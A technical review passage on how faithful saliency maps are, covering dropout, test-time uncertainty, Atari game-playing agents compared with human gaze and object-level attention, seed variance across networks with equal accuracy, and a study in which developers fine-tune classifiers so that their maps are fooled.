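The scores that SGDrop uses probably picked out influential units, though the evidence from the accuracy results is indirect. Removing 1 percent of the units by score changed VGG-16 more than ordinary dropout at a rate of 50 percent, and when Bertoin and colleagues raised the share to 5 percent, VGG-16 largely failed to learn Imagenette. But that failure could have another cause. SGDrop uses the correct label to choose the units, so the pattern of zeros may reveal the class, much as the holes did in ROAR. A network that learned to rely on this pattern would fail at test time, when no units are removed. Choosing the most active units without computing a gradient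 might work just as well.

### Redundancy and the deletion score

None of these studies compares the faithfulness of maps from matched networks trained with and without dropout, so the following is an inference from the measurements of hidden units. If dropout makes a network more redundant, it could lower the network's score in a single-patch test such as IDSDS without making its maps less faithful.

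Take two networks that look at a picture of a dog, with the head in patch A, the legs in patch B, the tail in patch C and grass in patch D. The first recognizes the dog by its head and gains a little from the tail, so its logit is $4a+c$, where each letter is 1 if the patch is visible and 0 if not. The second has learned that either the head or the legs will do, and its logit is $4\max(a,b)+c$. Both logits are 5 for the whole picture. Suppose the map for each network gives the Shapley values, which share the credit equally between A and B when either is enough:

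| Patch | First network: map score | First network: logit drop | Second network: map score | Second network: logit drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (head) | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| B (legs) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| C (tail) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D (grass) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rank correlation is 1 for the first network and −0.27 for the second. The second map describes its network reasonably well, but deleting one patch at a time never shows that the head and the legs matter.

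The inference depends on two conditions that the studies do not establish. First, the redundant units must draw on different patches. If two units both respond to the same flamingo feathers, blanking that one patch removes the evidence for both, and the test works as usual. Second, the network must use the second piece of evidence as a spare instead of adding it to the first. A logit of $2a+2b+c$ is also 5 for the whole picture, but with that logit the drops match the map exactly. The two forms differ by an interaction, since $\max(a,b)=a+b-ab$ for patches that are either visible or not. Lengerich and colleagues argue that dropout should suppress interactions, so their argument predicts higher deletion scores, while the argument from spare units predicts lower ones.

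Existing benchmark results are inconclusive about whether dropout lowers IDSDS. VGG networks normally have dropout in their fully connected layers and ResNets don't, yet VGG-16 had a higher IDSDS than the ResNet in Hesse and colleagues' tests. This is mild evidence that dropout doesn't lower the score much, but the networks also differ in depth and skip connections. The IDSDS procedure also fine-tunes every network on pictures with missing patches, which may lead all of them to use spare evidence and hide a difference that existed before fine-tuning.

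### Leaving dropout on

Some researchers deliberately leave dropout on at test time. They run the same image through the network $T$ times with fresh masks and compute a map $E_t$ each time, which gives every pixel a mean score and a spread:

$$\mu=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}E_t,\qquad\sigma=\sqrt{\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(E_t-\mu)^2}$$

If a pixel scores 3, 5, 4 and 4 in four runs, its mean is 4 and its standard deviation is 0.7. A pixel that scores 0, 8, 0 and 8 has the same mean but a standard deviation of 4. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Gradient-based Explanations in Neural Networks*, Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro (2024) divide the standard deviation by the mean to get the coefficient of variation, $\sigma/\mu$, which is 0.18 for the first pixel and 1 for the second. They treat a high value as a warning that the pixel's importance is uncertain. The ratio is awkward for pixels with a mean near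 zero, because it can be very large even when the standard deviation is small.

For plain gradients, the mean map exactly explains a predictor that averages the logits over the same masks, because the average of several gradients is the gradient of the average. It only approximates the map of the network with dropout off. The spread shows how much the thinned networks differ. Each map may be faithful to its own thinned network, so a large spread doesn't prove that the saliency method is wrong.

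Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro found that guided backpropagation's maps varied less than those from Integrated Gradients on small photographs and on pictures of faces, and concluded that its explanations are more certain. But the maps may vary less because guided backpropagation tends to reproduce the image regardless of the network's weights, so switching units on and off should hardly change them.

They also ran deletion and insertion tests on CIFAR-10, ranking pixels once by mean score and once by spread. Averaged over the ten classes, the dropout network's insertion results for guided backpropagation were 0.55 with the mean ranking and 0.54 with the spread ranking, and its deletion result was 0.32 with both. For Integrated Gradients, the mean and spread rankings gave 0.58 and 0.57 on insertion, and 0.37 and 0.35 on deletion. The spread map is therefore about as good as the mean map at finding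 influential pixels. This suggests that the spread is larger where the scores are larger, in which case it adds little information about which scores to distrust.

Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye (2024) adapted the randomization tests to the spread in a companion paper, *Sanity Checks for Explanation Uncertainty*. They expected the spread to grow when they randomized the weights or trained the network on random labels, since both destroy useful information. On CIFAR-10, they counted dropout as passing with both saliency methods, but they judged this by how much the maps changed (using SSIM), not by whether the spread grew. With random labels, the spread map for Integrated Gradients still had a similarity of 0.894 to the original, which is hard to call a pass. In their example for this method, randomizing the weights made the spread map almost blank, the opposite of what they had predicted.

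The paper compares the size of the spread directly on a set of housing data. Dropout with guided backpropagation passed the weight test but failed the label test. Dropout with LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs around one input, failed the weight test but passed the label test. Only ensembles, which are several networks trained separately, passed both tests with both methods. The paper's conclusion that dropout always passes doesn't match these results.

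Dropout also inflates the spread more for effects that depend on several inputs together. Lengerich and colleagues trained networks to predict the product of $k$ random on-off inputs, with enough data for every network to become confident. Leaving dropout on barely affected the prediction for $k=1$ but made it very uncertain for $k=4$. They measured predictions, but the same bias probably affects saliency maps. A pixel may have a high spread because its effect depends on many others, even if the network has learned its role well.

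### Why agents rarely train with dropout

Dropout is rare in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from reward. In *Consistent Dropout for Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Hausknecht and Wagener found that none of six popular open-source frameworks for training agents supported dropout.

They traced the difficulty to a mismatch between masks. The agent chooses an action under one random mask, but the training program draws a new mask before it recalculates the probability of that action and adjusts the weights to make it more or less likely. An action with a probability of 0.5 under the first mask might have a probability of 0.001 under the second. The logarithm of the probability, which the loss function uses, then drops from −0.7 to −6.9, and in bad cases the gradient explodes.

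Their remedy, consistent dropout, stores each mask along with the action and reuses it for the update. They tested it with two common training algorithms, A2C and PPO. On a simulated running robot, with a dropout rate of 0.1, A2C agents with ordinary dropout obtained none of the reward that agents without dropout did, while those with consistent dropout obtained 77 percent of it. For PPO, the figures were 61 and 95 percent. Consistent dropout also raised PPO's relative reward from 64 to 77 percent in the video game Breakout, but made no clear difference in Seaquest.

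Even without the mismatch, dropout helps agents less than it helps classifiers. Overfitting does little harm to an agent that trains and plays in the same game, and on the robot tasks the agents without dropout did slightly better on average. Earlier studies that Hausknecht and Wagener cite found that a dropout rate of 0.1 helped agents play new versions of a game but slowed training or reduced reward. Most published saliency maps of game-playing agents therefore probably come from networks trained without dropout.

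## Does higher reward mean better saliency maps in game-playing agents?

Reward is an even coarser measure than accuracy. A classifier is tested on thousands of unrelated pictures, but an agent's own actions determine which screens it sees, so one successful trick can earn points for an entire game. Most of the research uses games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s home console, because they are simple enough that a person can say which objects should matter.

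### What a map of an agent explains

A typical agent receives the last four frames of the game, which together show which way things are moving. Each frame is shrunk to 84 × 84 gray pixels. Three convolutional layers and a fully connected layer process the frames. The outputs depend on the training algorithm. With A2C, A3C and PPO, the network has an actor, which gives every possible action a probability, and a critic, which estimates the value of the situation, or the future reward the agent can expect. A deep Q-network (DQN) has no actor and instead estimates a Q-value for each action, which is the future reward to expect after taking it. The agent picks the action with the highest Q-value.

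A map can therefore explain an action or a value estimate. A Q-value mixes the two:

$$Q(s,a)=V(s)+A(s,a)$$

Here $V(s)$ is the value of situation $s$, and the advantage $A(s,a)$ is how much better or worse action $a$ is than the agent's usual play. Suppose the Q-values for left and right are 50.4 and 50.0. Nearly all of each Q-value reflects how well the game is going, and only the difference of 0.4 affects the choice. If hiding the displayed score lowered both Q-values by 10, a map of the Q-value would highlight the score, even though the agent would still go left.

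Something similar happens in Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine that must surface before its oxygen runs out. Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020), in *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, trained an agent that never learned to surface, but its value map still highlighted the oxygen bar. This is reasonable because an empty bar means the game is about to end, whether or not the agent can prevent it.

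The most widely used saliency method for agents comes from Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*. It blurs a small region of the current frame and measures how much the actor's logits $\pi_u$ change:

$$S_\pi(t,i,j)=\tfrac12\big\lVert\pi_u(I_{1:t})-\pi_u(I'_{1:t})\big\rVert^2$$

$I_{1:t}$ stands for all frames up to time $t$, and $I'_{1:t}$ is the same sequence with a blur around pixel $(i,j)$ in the last frame. For the critic, the value estimate replaces the logits. The formula adds up the changes for all actions, so a region can get a positive score even when blurring it doesn't change the softmax probabilities. For example, if an agent has three possible actions and a blur raises all three logits by 1, the region scores 1.5.

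Papers on agents often call the high-scoring regions of a saliency map the agent's "attention", but the word is a metaphor and refers only to the scores in the map.

### More human-like maps as the score rises

The main evidence for a link between reward and saliency maps comes from *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), which compared agents' maps with the eye movements of expert players. The experts played almost frame by frame, so they had time to look properly. Agents also reach bad situations that experts never get into, so the researchers trained a separate network to predict where an expert would look. Its predictions correlated with real gaze at 0.56, which is high for this kind of model, but the human maps in most of the comparisons are still estimates.

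They trained PPO agents on six games, saved them at ten points during training, and computed blur-based maps for 100 screens per game. They measured similarity to the human map with the correlation coefficient, which treats missing and extra highlights alike, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which mainly penalizes a map for leaving out places where people look. The KL divergence suits gaze data because people can keep track of an object without looking at it.

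Averaged over the games, the correlation with the human maps rose from 0.170 for untrained networks to 0.320 after training. More than half of the final similarity was therefore present before training, probably because blurring a conspicuous object affects the output of almost any network. The table shows how closely similarity followed the game score. For the recorded-gaze column, the researchers replaced the predictions with the places where people had actually looked, and measured the share of those places that the agent's map also marked. The last column compares 24 finished agents from several other training algorithms.

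| Game | During training, correlation measure | During training, KL measure | During training, recorded gaze | Across algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Freeway | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Frostbite | 0.79 | 0.62 | −0.46 | 0.30 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.93 |
| Seaquest | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| Average | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

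Guo and colleagues describe the correlations for all games as significant, but two of the KL figures (Breakout and Frostbite) narrowly miss the 5 percent level. The training columns also share a weakness with Jia and colleagues' figures for classifiers, because the score and the similarity both rise during training. One control slightly reduces this concern, because similarity to a map of low-level visual features such as color and brightness tended to fall as the score rose, with an average correlation of −0.26. For similarity to a simple map of movement, the average correlation with the score was 0.40, although it reached 0.82 in Ms. Pac-Man, not far below the figure for human gaze.

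The comparison across algorithms is better evidence because it doesn't depend on a shared trend. But it includes three to five copies of each algorithm's agent, which are hardly independent, and the result for Frostbite is not significant.

The sixth game, Montezuma's Revenge, has no correlation because the agents never scored a point. Their maps still became more human-like during training.

### Human-like is not the same as faithful

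These figures measure plausibility. A person's gaze shows what a person uses, but an agent may do well or badly using something else. The researchers' experiments with the discount factor $\gamma$, which determines how much future rewards count, provide an example. A reward $t$ steps away has a weight of $\gamma^t$, so a point 50 steps ahead has a weight of 0.005 when $\gamma=0.9$ and 0.6 when $\gamma=0.99$. Across the games, the maps were most human-like at $\gamma=0.9$. At 0.9999, the map of a Breakout agent highlighted the number of remaining lives, which people rarely look at because they can remember it. That map is less human-like, but it is correct if the agent's choices depend on the number of lives.

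Agents also made bad decisions when their maps were human-like. The researchers collected 100 screens per game from just before an agent lost a life. In Montezuma's Revenge, the maps for these screens were less human-like than usual, which suggests that the agents had missed the danger. In Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest, they were more human-like. One Ms. Pac-Man map showed both Pac-Man and the approaching ghost, but the agent still ran into the ghost. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes this use of gaze to understand failures, which seems more promising than using gaze to grade maps. If a map is faithful and matches human gaze on a fatal screen, it points to a fault in how the agent chose its action.

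### High scores for the wrong reasons

Greydanus and colleagues built agents whose reward was deliberately misleading. They encoded a strong "expert" agent's preferred action as a row of bright and dark pixels at the top of each frame, then trained new agents to copy the expert. These agents could ignore the game and choose actions from the hint pixels alone. Control agents were trained the same way, but with random hint pixels. After three million frames, both groups scored at or above the human baseline, and the researchers couldn't tell them apart by watching them play.

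The maps separated the two kinds of agent in all three games tested. They highlighted the hint pixels for agents with useful hints, and the ball, the paddle and other parts of the game for the controls. The researchers also showed 31 students videos of one agent of each kind playing Breakout and asked which had the more robust strategy. Eleven chose the control agent from the plain videos, and 18 did after seeing the maps. The hint was an extreme case, though, because it contained the complete answer in a place where nothing else happened. The experiment shows that the method can detect a blatant shortcut, but a subtler one might not stand out.

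Rosynski and colleagues accidentally discovered faults in one of their Seaquest networks, which had separate branches for value and advantage. It scored 3,000 to 3,500 points, about as many as a standard network of the same general type, so the score gave them no reason to look for errors. Guided backpropagation maps, however, showed orderly gradients in the advantage branch and strong but chaotic ones in the value branch. The researchers then found two programming errors there, a wrongly connected layer and a mistake in the step that merges the branches. Their best agent with this design scored 9,521 points, so the errors may have lowered the score a great deal.

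Another of their agents earned a high reward with a memorized strategy. It stayed at one depth and shot left or right whenever something appeared there. The maps had strong gradients on fish at that depth and hardly any on fish above or below. Rosynski and colleagues conclude that guided backpropagation is not merely an edge detector for agents. An edge detector would have marked all the fish alike, but this result doesn't overturn the earlier tests because they didn't randomize any weights.

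In Pong, a better agent can have a less intuitive saliency map. *Visual Rationalizations in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Atari Games* (Weitkamp et al., 2019) compares an agent trained for 500,000 frames, which won by 14.99 points on average, with one trained for at least 40 million, which won by the maximum of 21. The weaker agent followed the ball, and its Grad-CAM maps highlighted it. The stronger agent had found a shot that the opponent could never return. It hit the ball once per round, retreated to a corner, and mostly did not react to the ball.

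Greydanus and colleagues saw something similar in an agent that beat the same built-in opponent more than 95 percent of the time. The map showed little except the agent's own paddle while the ball approached. They concluded that the agent relied on the ball's predictable path and had overfitted to this opponent. The conclusion is plausible, but their agent had a memory, and the method blurs only the latest frame. An agent that remembers the ball's earlier positions can play without seeing it clearly for one frame, so a low saliency score doesn't prove that the ball was unimportant.

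*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) describes a third Pong agent, a DQN with a sensible saliency map that highlighted the ball and both paddles, as if the agent were aiming past its opponent. The agent easily won the normal game but could no longer return the ball when the researchers made the opponent invisible. *HackAtari* (2024), a collection of modified Atari games, describes the same fault as following the enemy instead of the ball. The opponent's paddle moves with the ball, so its position is a good substitute for the ball's. The map correctly included that paddle but couldn't show that the agent was helpless without it, because saliency scores don't distinguish cues that are merely useful from those the agent needs.

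The flaw appeared only when the game changed. More generally, an agent's reward depends on how it is tested. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) takes agents trained on the original games and tests them on simplified or recolored versions without further training. An agent that relies on the right features should do at least as well on these versions as on the originals.

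An experiment with CoinRun shows how much can depend on this choice. In CoinRun, a game with unlimited computer-generated levels, the player runs and jumps to reach a coin. Researchers trained agents on different numbers of levels and identified eight features in each network. Two people then judged whether each feature consistently picked out the same kind of object and whether its effect on the value estimate made sense. The figures are averages over two agents, and those in the last column are also averaged over both judges.

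| Training levels | Training levels completed (%) | New levels completed (%) | Features judged interpretable (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.97 | 63.0 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 99.69 | 74.2 | 14 |
| 10,000 | 99.43 | 97.5 | 68 |
| 100,000 | 99.47 | 99.3 | 84 |

Performance on the training levels is almost constant, or slightly better for the agents with the least interpretable features. Performance on new levels rises with interpretability, except between 100 and 1,000 training levels. The judges' ratings are subjective and measure plausibility. The features of the network trained on 100 levels focused on background objects, and its value estimate rose smoothly, as if it had memorized how long each level takes. A saliency map that highlighted background objects would have been a fair description of that network.

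### Testing the story told about a map

Researchers can easily interpret a saliency map that highlights an opponent's paddle as evidence about how the agent aims. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, checked how often researchers test such interpretations. In 11 of the 90 papers they reviewed, they found 46 claims about agents that used saliency maps as evidence. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behavior, and only three came with any further experiment. Some could not be tested even in principle, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

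They recommend stating a claim in three parts: which object is salient, what the agent has supposedly learned, and what behavior should result. A researcher can then change the game and see whether the prediction holds. They used Toybox, a version of some Atari games that lets researchers set the position of every object. Moving an object in Toybox creates a valid screen of a different situation, whereas blurring pixels creates a screen that could never occur in the game. They tested three claims on agents trained with A2C.

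The most famous claim based on saliency maps is that Breakout agents learn to dig a tunnel through the bricks and aim the ball at it. The map highlighted the tunnel, but when the researchers moved the bricks sideways or mirrored the whole screen, the tunnel's saliency scores changed considerably, so the agent had not learned a general rule about tunnels.

In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure. The researchers froze the score, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. These changes reduced the agents' reward by varying amounts, but the saliency of the score stayed much the same. Changes in reward correlated only weakly with changes in saliency (0.041 to 0.274).

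Enemies did not become more salient as they got closer, contrary to their third claim and the impression one gets from watching the videos. Over 1,000 frames, the correlations for the five enemies ranged from −0.298 to 0.119. When the researchers moved the enemies, the correlations were between −0.063 and 0.039.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for forming hypotheses but can't confirm them. This is sound advice, but their experiments undermine people's interpretations of the maps more than the maps themselves. If an agent had learned to use a tunnel only on one side of the screen, a faithful map should change when the tunnel moves. The Amidar result partly supports the map, which marked the score display as important, because tampering with the display did hurt the agent's performance. However, the map didn't show which numbers would do harm.

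The CoinRun researchers tested their maps by changing the network instead of the game. They edited the weights to suppress a feature that seemed to detect buzzsaws. The share of levels lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37 to 12.76 percent, with no measurable effect on other causes of failure, so the feature did detect buzzsaws, as the maps had suggested. But the original agent lost 32.20 percent of levels to buzzsaws when they were invisible, so the edited network must have had other ways of detecting them.

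### Attention by object

In November 2025, researchers introduced a method that turns maps into numbers for each object, so that they could compare many agents and then test the differences. For each of about 50 screens, a program scores the pixels with LRP and adds up the scores that fall on the ball, the paddle, the bricks and so on. For other saliency methods, the calculation is

$$\tilde h(o)=\frac1N\sum_{x}\sum_{p\in P_o(x)}S_p(x),$$

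where $P_o(x)$ is the set of pixels that object $o$ covers in screen $x$, $S_p(x)$ is the score of pixel $p$, and $N$ is the number of screens. If the ball, the paddle and the bricks have totals of 3, 1 and 6, the bricks have 60 percent of the attention.

These percentages favor large objects, and bricks cover far more of the screen than a ball does. This makes the percentages better for comparing agents on the same screens than for comparing objects. They can also leave out the background, which received more than 60 percent of the total in one of the test games with each of the three methods other than LRP.

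The researchers trained ten agents with each of four algorithms, all using the same network design, on four Atari games. In Breakout, all the agents first shifted from the bricks and the score display to the ball and the paddle, before their scores had noticeably improved. After that they diverged:

| Algorithm | Final Breakout score | Attention on the bricks | Effect of recoloring the bricks |
|---|---|---|---|
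| A2C | About 400 | About 20% | Almost none |
| PPO | About 400 | About 20% | Almost none |
| QR-DQN | About 400 | About 60% | Near-total failure |
| DQN | About 200 | About 60% | Near-total failure |

(QR-DQN is a variant of DQN that estimates the whole range of possible future rewards.)

The comparison of QR-DQN with A2C and PPO is the most informative because all three have similar scores, whereas DQN's lower score could have reflected a worse strategy overall. The last column gives the change in reward as a fraction of the original, $\Delta r=(r_{\text{changed}}-r_{\text{original}})/r_{\text{original}}$, so a fall from 400 to 20 would be −0.95. This value approached −1 for DQN and QR-DQN. Recoloring the wall or the score display, which received little attention, had no measurable effect on any agent.

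Recolored bricks are unfamiliar to every agent, so this test could have had the same out-of-domain problem as a deletion test. The two controls make that unlikely, because A2C and PPO coped with the same bricks and all four algorithms coped with other recolored objects. The attention profile had predicted which agents would fail, which the scores could not have done.

The four algorithms fall into two groups, however, and these differ in more than their maps. DQN and QR-DQN learn from a replay buffer, a store of past experiences that they reuse many times. The researchers suspected that this reuse repeatedly exposes the agents to rare patterns of bricks, so they varied the buffer size from 100 to 1,000,000 experiences. Larger buffers raised the attention on the bricks from about 25 to about 60 percent. DQN agents with small buffers scored about as well as those with large ones and performed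 better when the bricks were recolored. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN, so something else must contribute to its dependence on the bricks.

Their second experiment used a custom version of Pong to vary the reward. The first variant had one ball. The second added another ball that was worth nothing. In the third, the agent earned a point for hitting the extra ball and lost one for missing it. After training 50 agents on each variant, the researchers found that attention went mainly to the original ball in the first two and to the extra ball in the third. They then gave 20 agents per variant 100 trials in which they could reach only one ball. On average, agents went more often for the ball that received more attention, and swapping the balls' colors made no difference.

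This result is a little less impressive than it sounds, because we could have predicted most of it from the reward without a map. In the more interesting second variant, the agents kept some attention on the worthless ball and sometimes chased it, which their designers had not intended. But the two balls started from the center in mirror-image directions, so until a paddle hit one of them, an agent could infer the valuable ball's position from the worthless ball's. Some attention to the worthless ball may therefore have been useful.

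The third experiment was a simulated arm with muscles that had to press whichever of four buttons matched a color on a screen. Its network received camera images and the positions and movements of the arm's joints (proprioception). With fixed buttons, the agent could reach the right place from memory, and its maps showed little attention on the buttons. The researchers trained other agents with buttons that moved by 10 cm, and the maps of these agents showed significantly more attention on the buttons. These agents had more sensible maps but earned far less reward (−4.5 compared with 76.4) because their task was harder. The experiment would be stronger if the researchers had also moved the buttons for agents trained with fixed ones, to see whether they failed. A repeat with gradient maps showed the same trend but was inconclusive.

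This design largely meets the objections of Atrey and colleagues. It replaces impressions from videos with numbers, covers dozens of agents instead of one, and tests predictions by changing the game. The main results for Breakout and Pong also held with plain gradients, SmoothGrad and blurring. But part of the criticism still stands. Recoloring the bricks shows that an agent depends on how they look but not what it uses them for, so the story about tunnels remains unresolved. The researchers also needed to know in advance which objects to label. A profile of ball, paddle and bricks leaves out the distance between two objects, which the network may be using.

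### Which method suits which question

Agents' saliency maps need tests that don't rely on reward or human gaze. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) compared five removal methods on DQN agents for four games, using 1,000 screens from each game. The methods were the blurring method, three methods from image classification (occlusion, RISE and LIME), and SARFA, which tries to separate a region's effect on the chosen action from its effect on everything else.

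They first randomized the networks' weights. Most of the methods passed, but the blurring maps changed little when the output layer became random, although that layer has the most direct influence on the choice of action. Replacing the blur with black made little difference. Measuring changes in only the chosen action, instead of all of them, made the maps depend much more on the weights, so the formula's sum over all actions seems to be a practical problem. Guo and colleagues used the same formula, so their human-like maps may reflect which objects the network detects more than which ones determine its moves. This is a guess, since the benchmark tested DQN and Guo and colleagues used PPO.

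Huber and colleagues then ran an insertion test, in which they covered the screens either in black or with random values and uncovered 84 pixels at a time. They measured the Q-value to indicate how well a map explains the value of the situation, and the advantage to indicate how well it explains the choice of action.

No method was best throughout. With a black cover, SARFA was best for the advantage in three of the four games, and occlusion or LIME was best for the Q-value. In the examples the researchers looked at, SARFA's maps never highlighted the displayed score, while the other methods' maps regularly did. Both kinds of map can be right, because the score can affect the Q-values without affecting which action the agent chooses, as with the Q-values of 50.4 and 50.0. With a random cover, the ranking changed. For the advantage in Frostbite and Space Invaders, purely random maps beat all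 the methods until the researchers gave SARFA and occlusion a different fill.

The DQN agents for Breakout and Space Invaders play very well, while those for Frostbite and Ms. Pac-Man play badly. The table compares the best saliency map for each game with a random one, using the black cover.

| Game | Agent's play | Advantage, best map | Advantage, random map | Q-value, best map | Q-value, random map |
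|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Good | 0.71 | 0.07 | 7.48 | 2.13 |
| Space Invaders | Good | 0.59 | 0.13 | 1.11 | 0.56 |
| Frostbite | Poor | 1.22 | 0.16 | 5.65 | 0.51 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | Poor | 1.70 | 0.06 | 3.08 | 0.53 |

For the advantage, the gap between the best map and a random one is larger for the two poor players. The Q-value shows no clear pattern. The units differ from game to game, and each game has only one agent, so the larger gap isn't evidence that bad players have better maps. Finding out whether reward and faithfulness are correlated would require the same test on agents of different strength in a single game.

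## Why equal performance does not imply equal explanations

Even if stronger agents or classifiers tended to have more faithful saliency maps, equal performance would not guarantee equal maps. Two networks can have identical outputs for every image in a dataset, even when each image has only two pixels, and still have different saliency maps that are both correct.

### Two pixels that always agree

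Suppose pixels $a$ and $b$ have the same value in every training and test image, and three networks compute a logit as $2a$, $2b$ and $a+b$.

| Logit | Output at a = b = 0.7 | Gradient | Output if only a falls to 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2a$ | 1.4 | (2, 0) | 0.4 |
| $2b$ | 1.4 | (0, 2) | 1.4 |
| $a+b$ | 1.4 | (1, 1) | 0.9 |

The three networks have the same accuracy, loss and calibration because they produce the same logits for every image in the data. Each gradient correctly describes only its own network, as the last column confirms. But the image in that column never occurs in the data, so no measure of performance on the data can distinguish the networks.

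Training doesn't settle the matter either. Since $a$ and $b$ are equal, each step of gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount, and the difference between them stays at its random starting value. Weights that start at 0.3 and −0.1 end at 1.2 and 0.8, while weights that start at −0.5 and 0.5 end at 0.5 and 1.5. (A penalty on large weights would slowly shrink the difference.)

A deletion test can distinguish the three networks only by using images in which $a$ and $b$ differ, which brings back the out-of-domain problem. Fine-tuning on images with missing pixels would avoid that problem, but it would push all three networks toward equal weights, removing the difference the test was meant to detect.

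### One network, two methods

Accuracy also stays the same when only the saliency method changes, even if one of the maps is wrong. For the network $2a$, a saliency method that returned each pixel's brightness would give (0.7, 0.7), which wrongly assigns importance to $b$. Hesse and colleagues' IDSDS scores varied widely between methods on a single ResNet-50.

Such differences between methods can persist after retraining. *CASE* (2025) describes a test of class sensitivity, which is how much a map changes when the class being explained changes. The test ranked the methods in the same order for five DenseNet-201 networks trained from different random seeds.

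Some methods even give different maps for effectively the same network. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compares two digit classifiers with identical outputs. One takes pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. In the two-pixel example, shifting the input this way would turn $2a$ into $2a'+2$, where $a'=a-1$. For a white pixel, the gradient is 2 in both versions, but input times gradient is 2 in the first and 0 in the second. In the paper's experiment, plain gradients and guided backpropagation gave the same map for both classifiers, but input times gradient gave different maps. Integrated Gradients also gave different maps with a baseline of zero, but the same map with a black baseline.

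### The same training, a different random start

Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, measured how much maps depend on chance in training. They trained 30 copies of ResNet-18 on Imagenette, and the copies' validation accuracy varied only from 87.4 to 89.1 percent. For each image, they computed the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of every pixel's score across the copies, and took the ratio of their overall sizes as a signal-to-noise ratio:

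$$\mathrm{SNR}=\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert_2}{\lVert\sigma\rVert_2}$$

For plain gradients the ratio was 0.59, so the part that varied between copies was about 70 percent larger than the part they shared. In one picture of a golf ball, the area that a single network's map highlighted barely overlapped with the average map. The table gives the ratios for Imagenette. SHAP estimates Shapley values, and SmoothGrad was applied to Integrated Gradients.

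| Method | VGG-19 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Gradient | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| DeepLift | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| LIME | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Grad-CAM, intermediate layer | 0.75 | 1.17 | 1.25 |
| Grad-CAM, last layer | 1.37 | 2.36 | 3.17 |

For comparison, 30 maps of pure noise centered on zero would have a ratio of about 0.18. But the ratio favors methods whose scores are all positive. Random scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 would reach 1.73, because their mean is far from zero. Standard Grad-CAM discards negative values, so its lead may be partly an artifact. Woerl and colleagues also compared the methods by structural similarity on four images and got a similar ranking, so the artifact is unlikely to explain all of that lead.

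The ratio did not correlate with the quality of the network's prediction for an image. Starting every copy from the same weights raised the ratio only from 0.69 to 0.83, so other random choices, such as the order of the training images, also matter. In smaller networks trained on pictures of clothing, extra width raised the ratio, while extra depth, ReLUs and max pooling lowered it.

They address this by averaging the maps of many independently trained networks. The ratio grows with the square root of the number of networks, so 30 networks raise it about 5.5-fold and 50 about 7-fold. Averaging suits their purpose of learning about the data, for example which features of a tissue sample predict how a tumor responds to treatment. It is much less suitable for explaining one deployed network. Averaging the maps of $2a$ and $2b$ gives (1, 1), which is wrong for both, and a faithful map may need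 to show how a network differs from its copies.

More recent research also found that maps vary, by an amount that depends on which source of randomness in training is changed. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 networks, separately varying the starting weights, the order of the data or the dropout masks. The Rashomon effect occurs when many different models fit the same data about equally well. They compared maps only between networks that gave the same answer for the same image, and still found that networks with similar performance could rely on different features. The starting weights generally mattered most on tabular data, while the effects of the three sources differed less on images.

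*Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* reports that saliency maps were typically stable across random seeds within one architecture but agreed only weakly between architectures, even when the architectures predicted people's ratings about equally well. The stability probably comes from the study's design, which retrained only a small output network each time and kept the convolutional layers frozen.

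Coarser summaries may also be more stable than single saliency maps. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) compares networks by correlating how they rank regions of the image, and these correlations changed little across seeds.

### Changing a network to change its map

Chance produces different maps by accident, but a developer can also produce them on purpose. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, fine-tuned ImageNet classifiers with a loss that rewards both correct answers and a chosen kind of map:

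$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{class}}+\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{map}}$$

In one version, $\mathcal L_{\text{map}}$ is the squared difference between the network's map and a target that highlights only the border of the image. In another, it is the total score of the pixels that ranked highest in the original map. The table shows Grad-CAM results on 10,000 new images, using thresholds the researchers set for counting a map as fooled.

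| Network | Original accuracy (%) | Frame version: maps fooled (%) | Accuracy (%) | Top-pixel version: maps fooled (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 72.4 | 89.2 | 71.5 | 96.0 | 72.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 97.3 | 74.2 | 99.9 | 74.7 |
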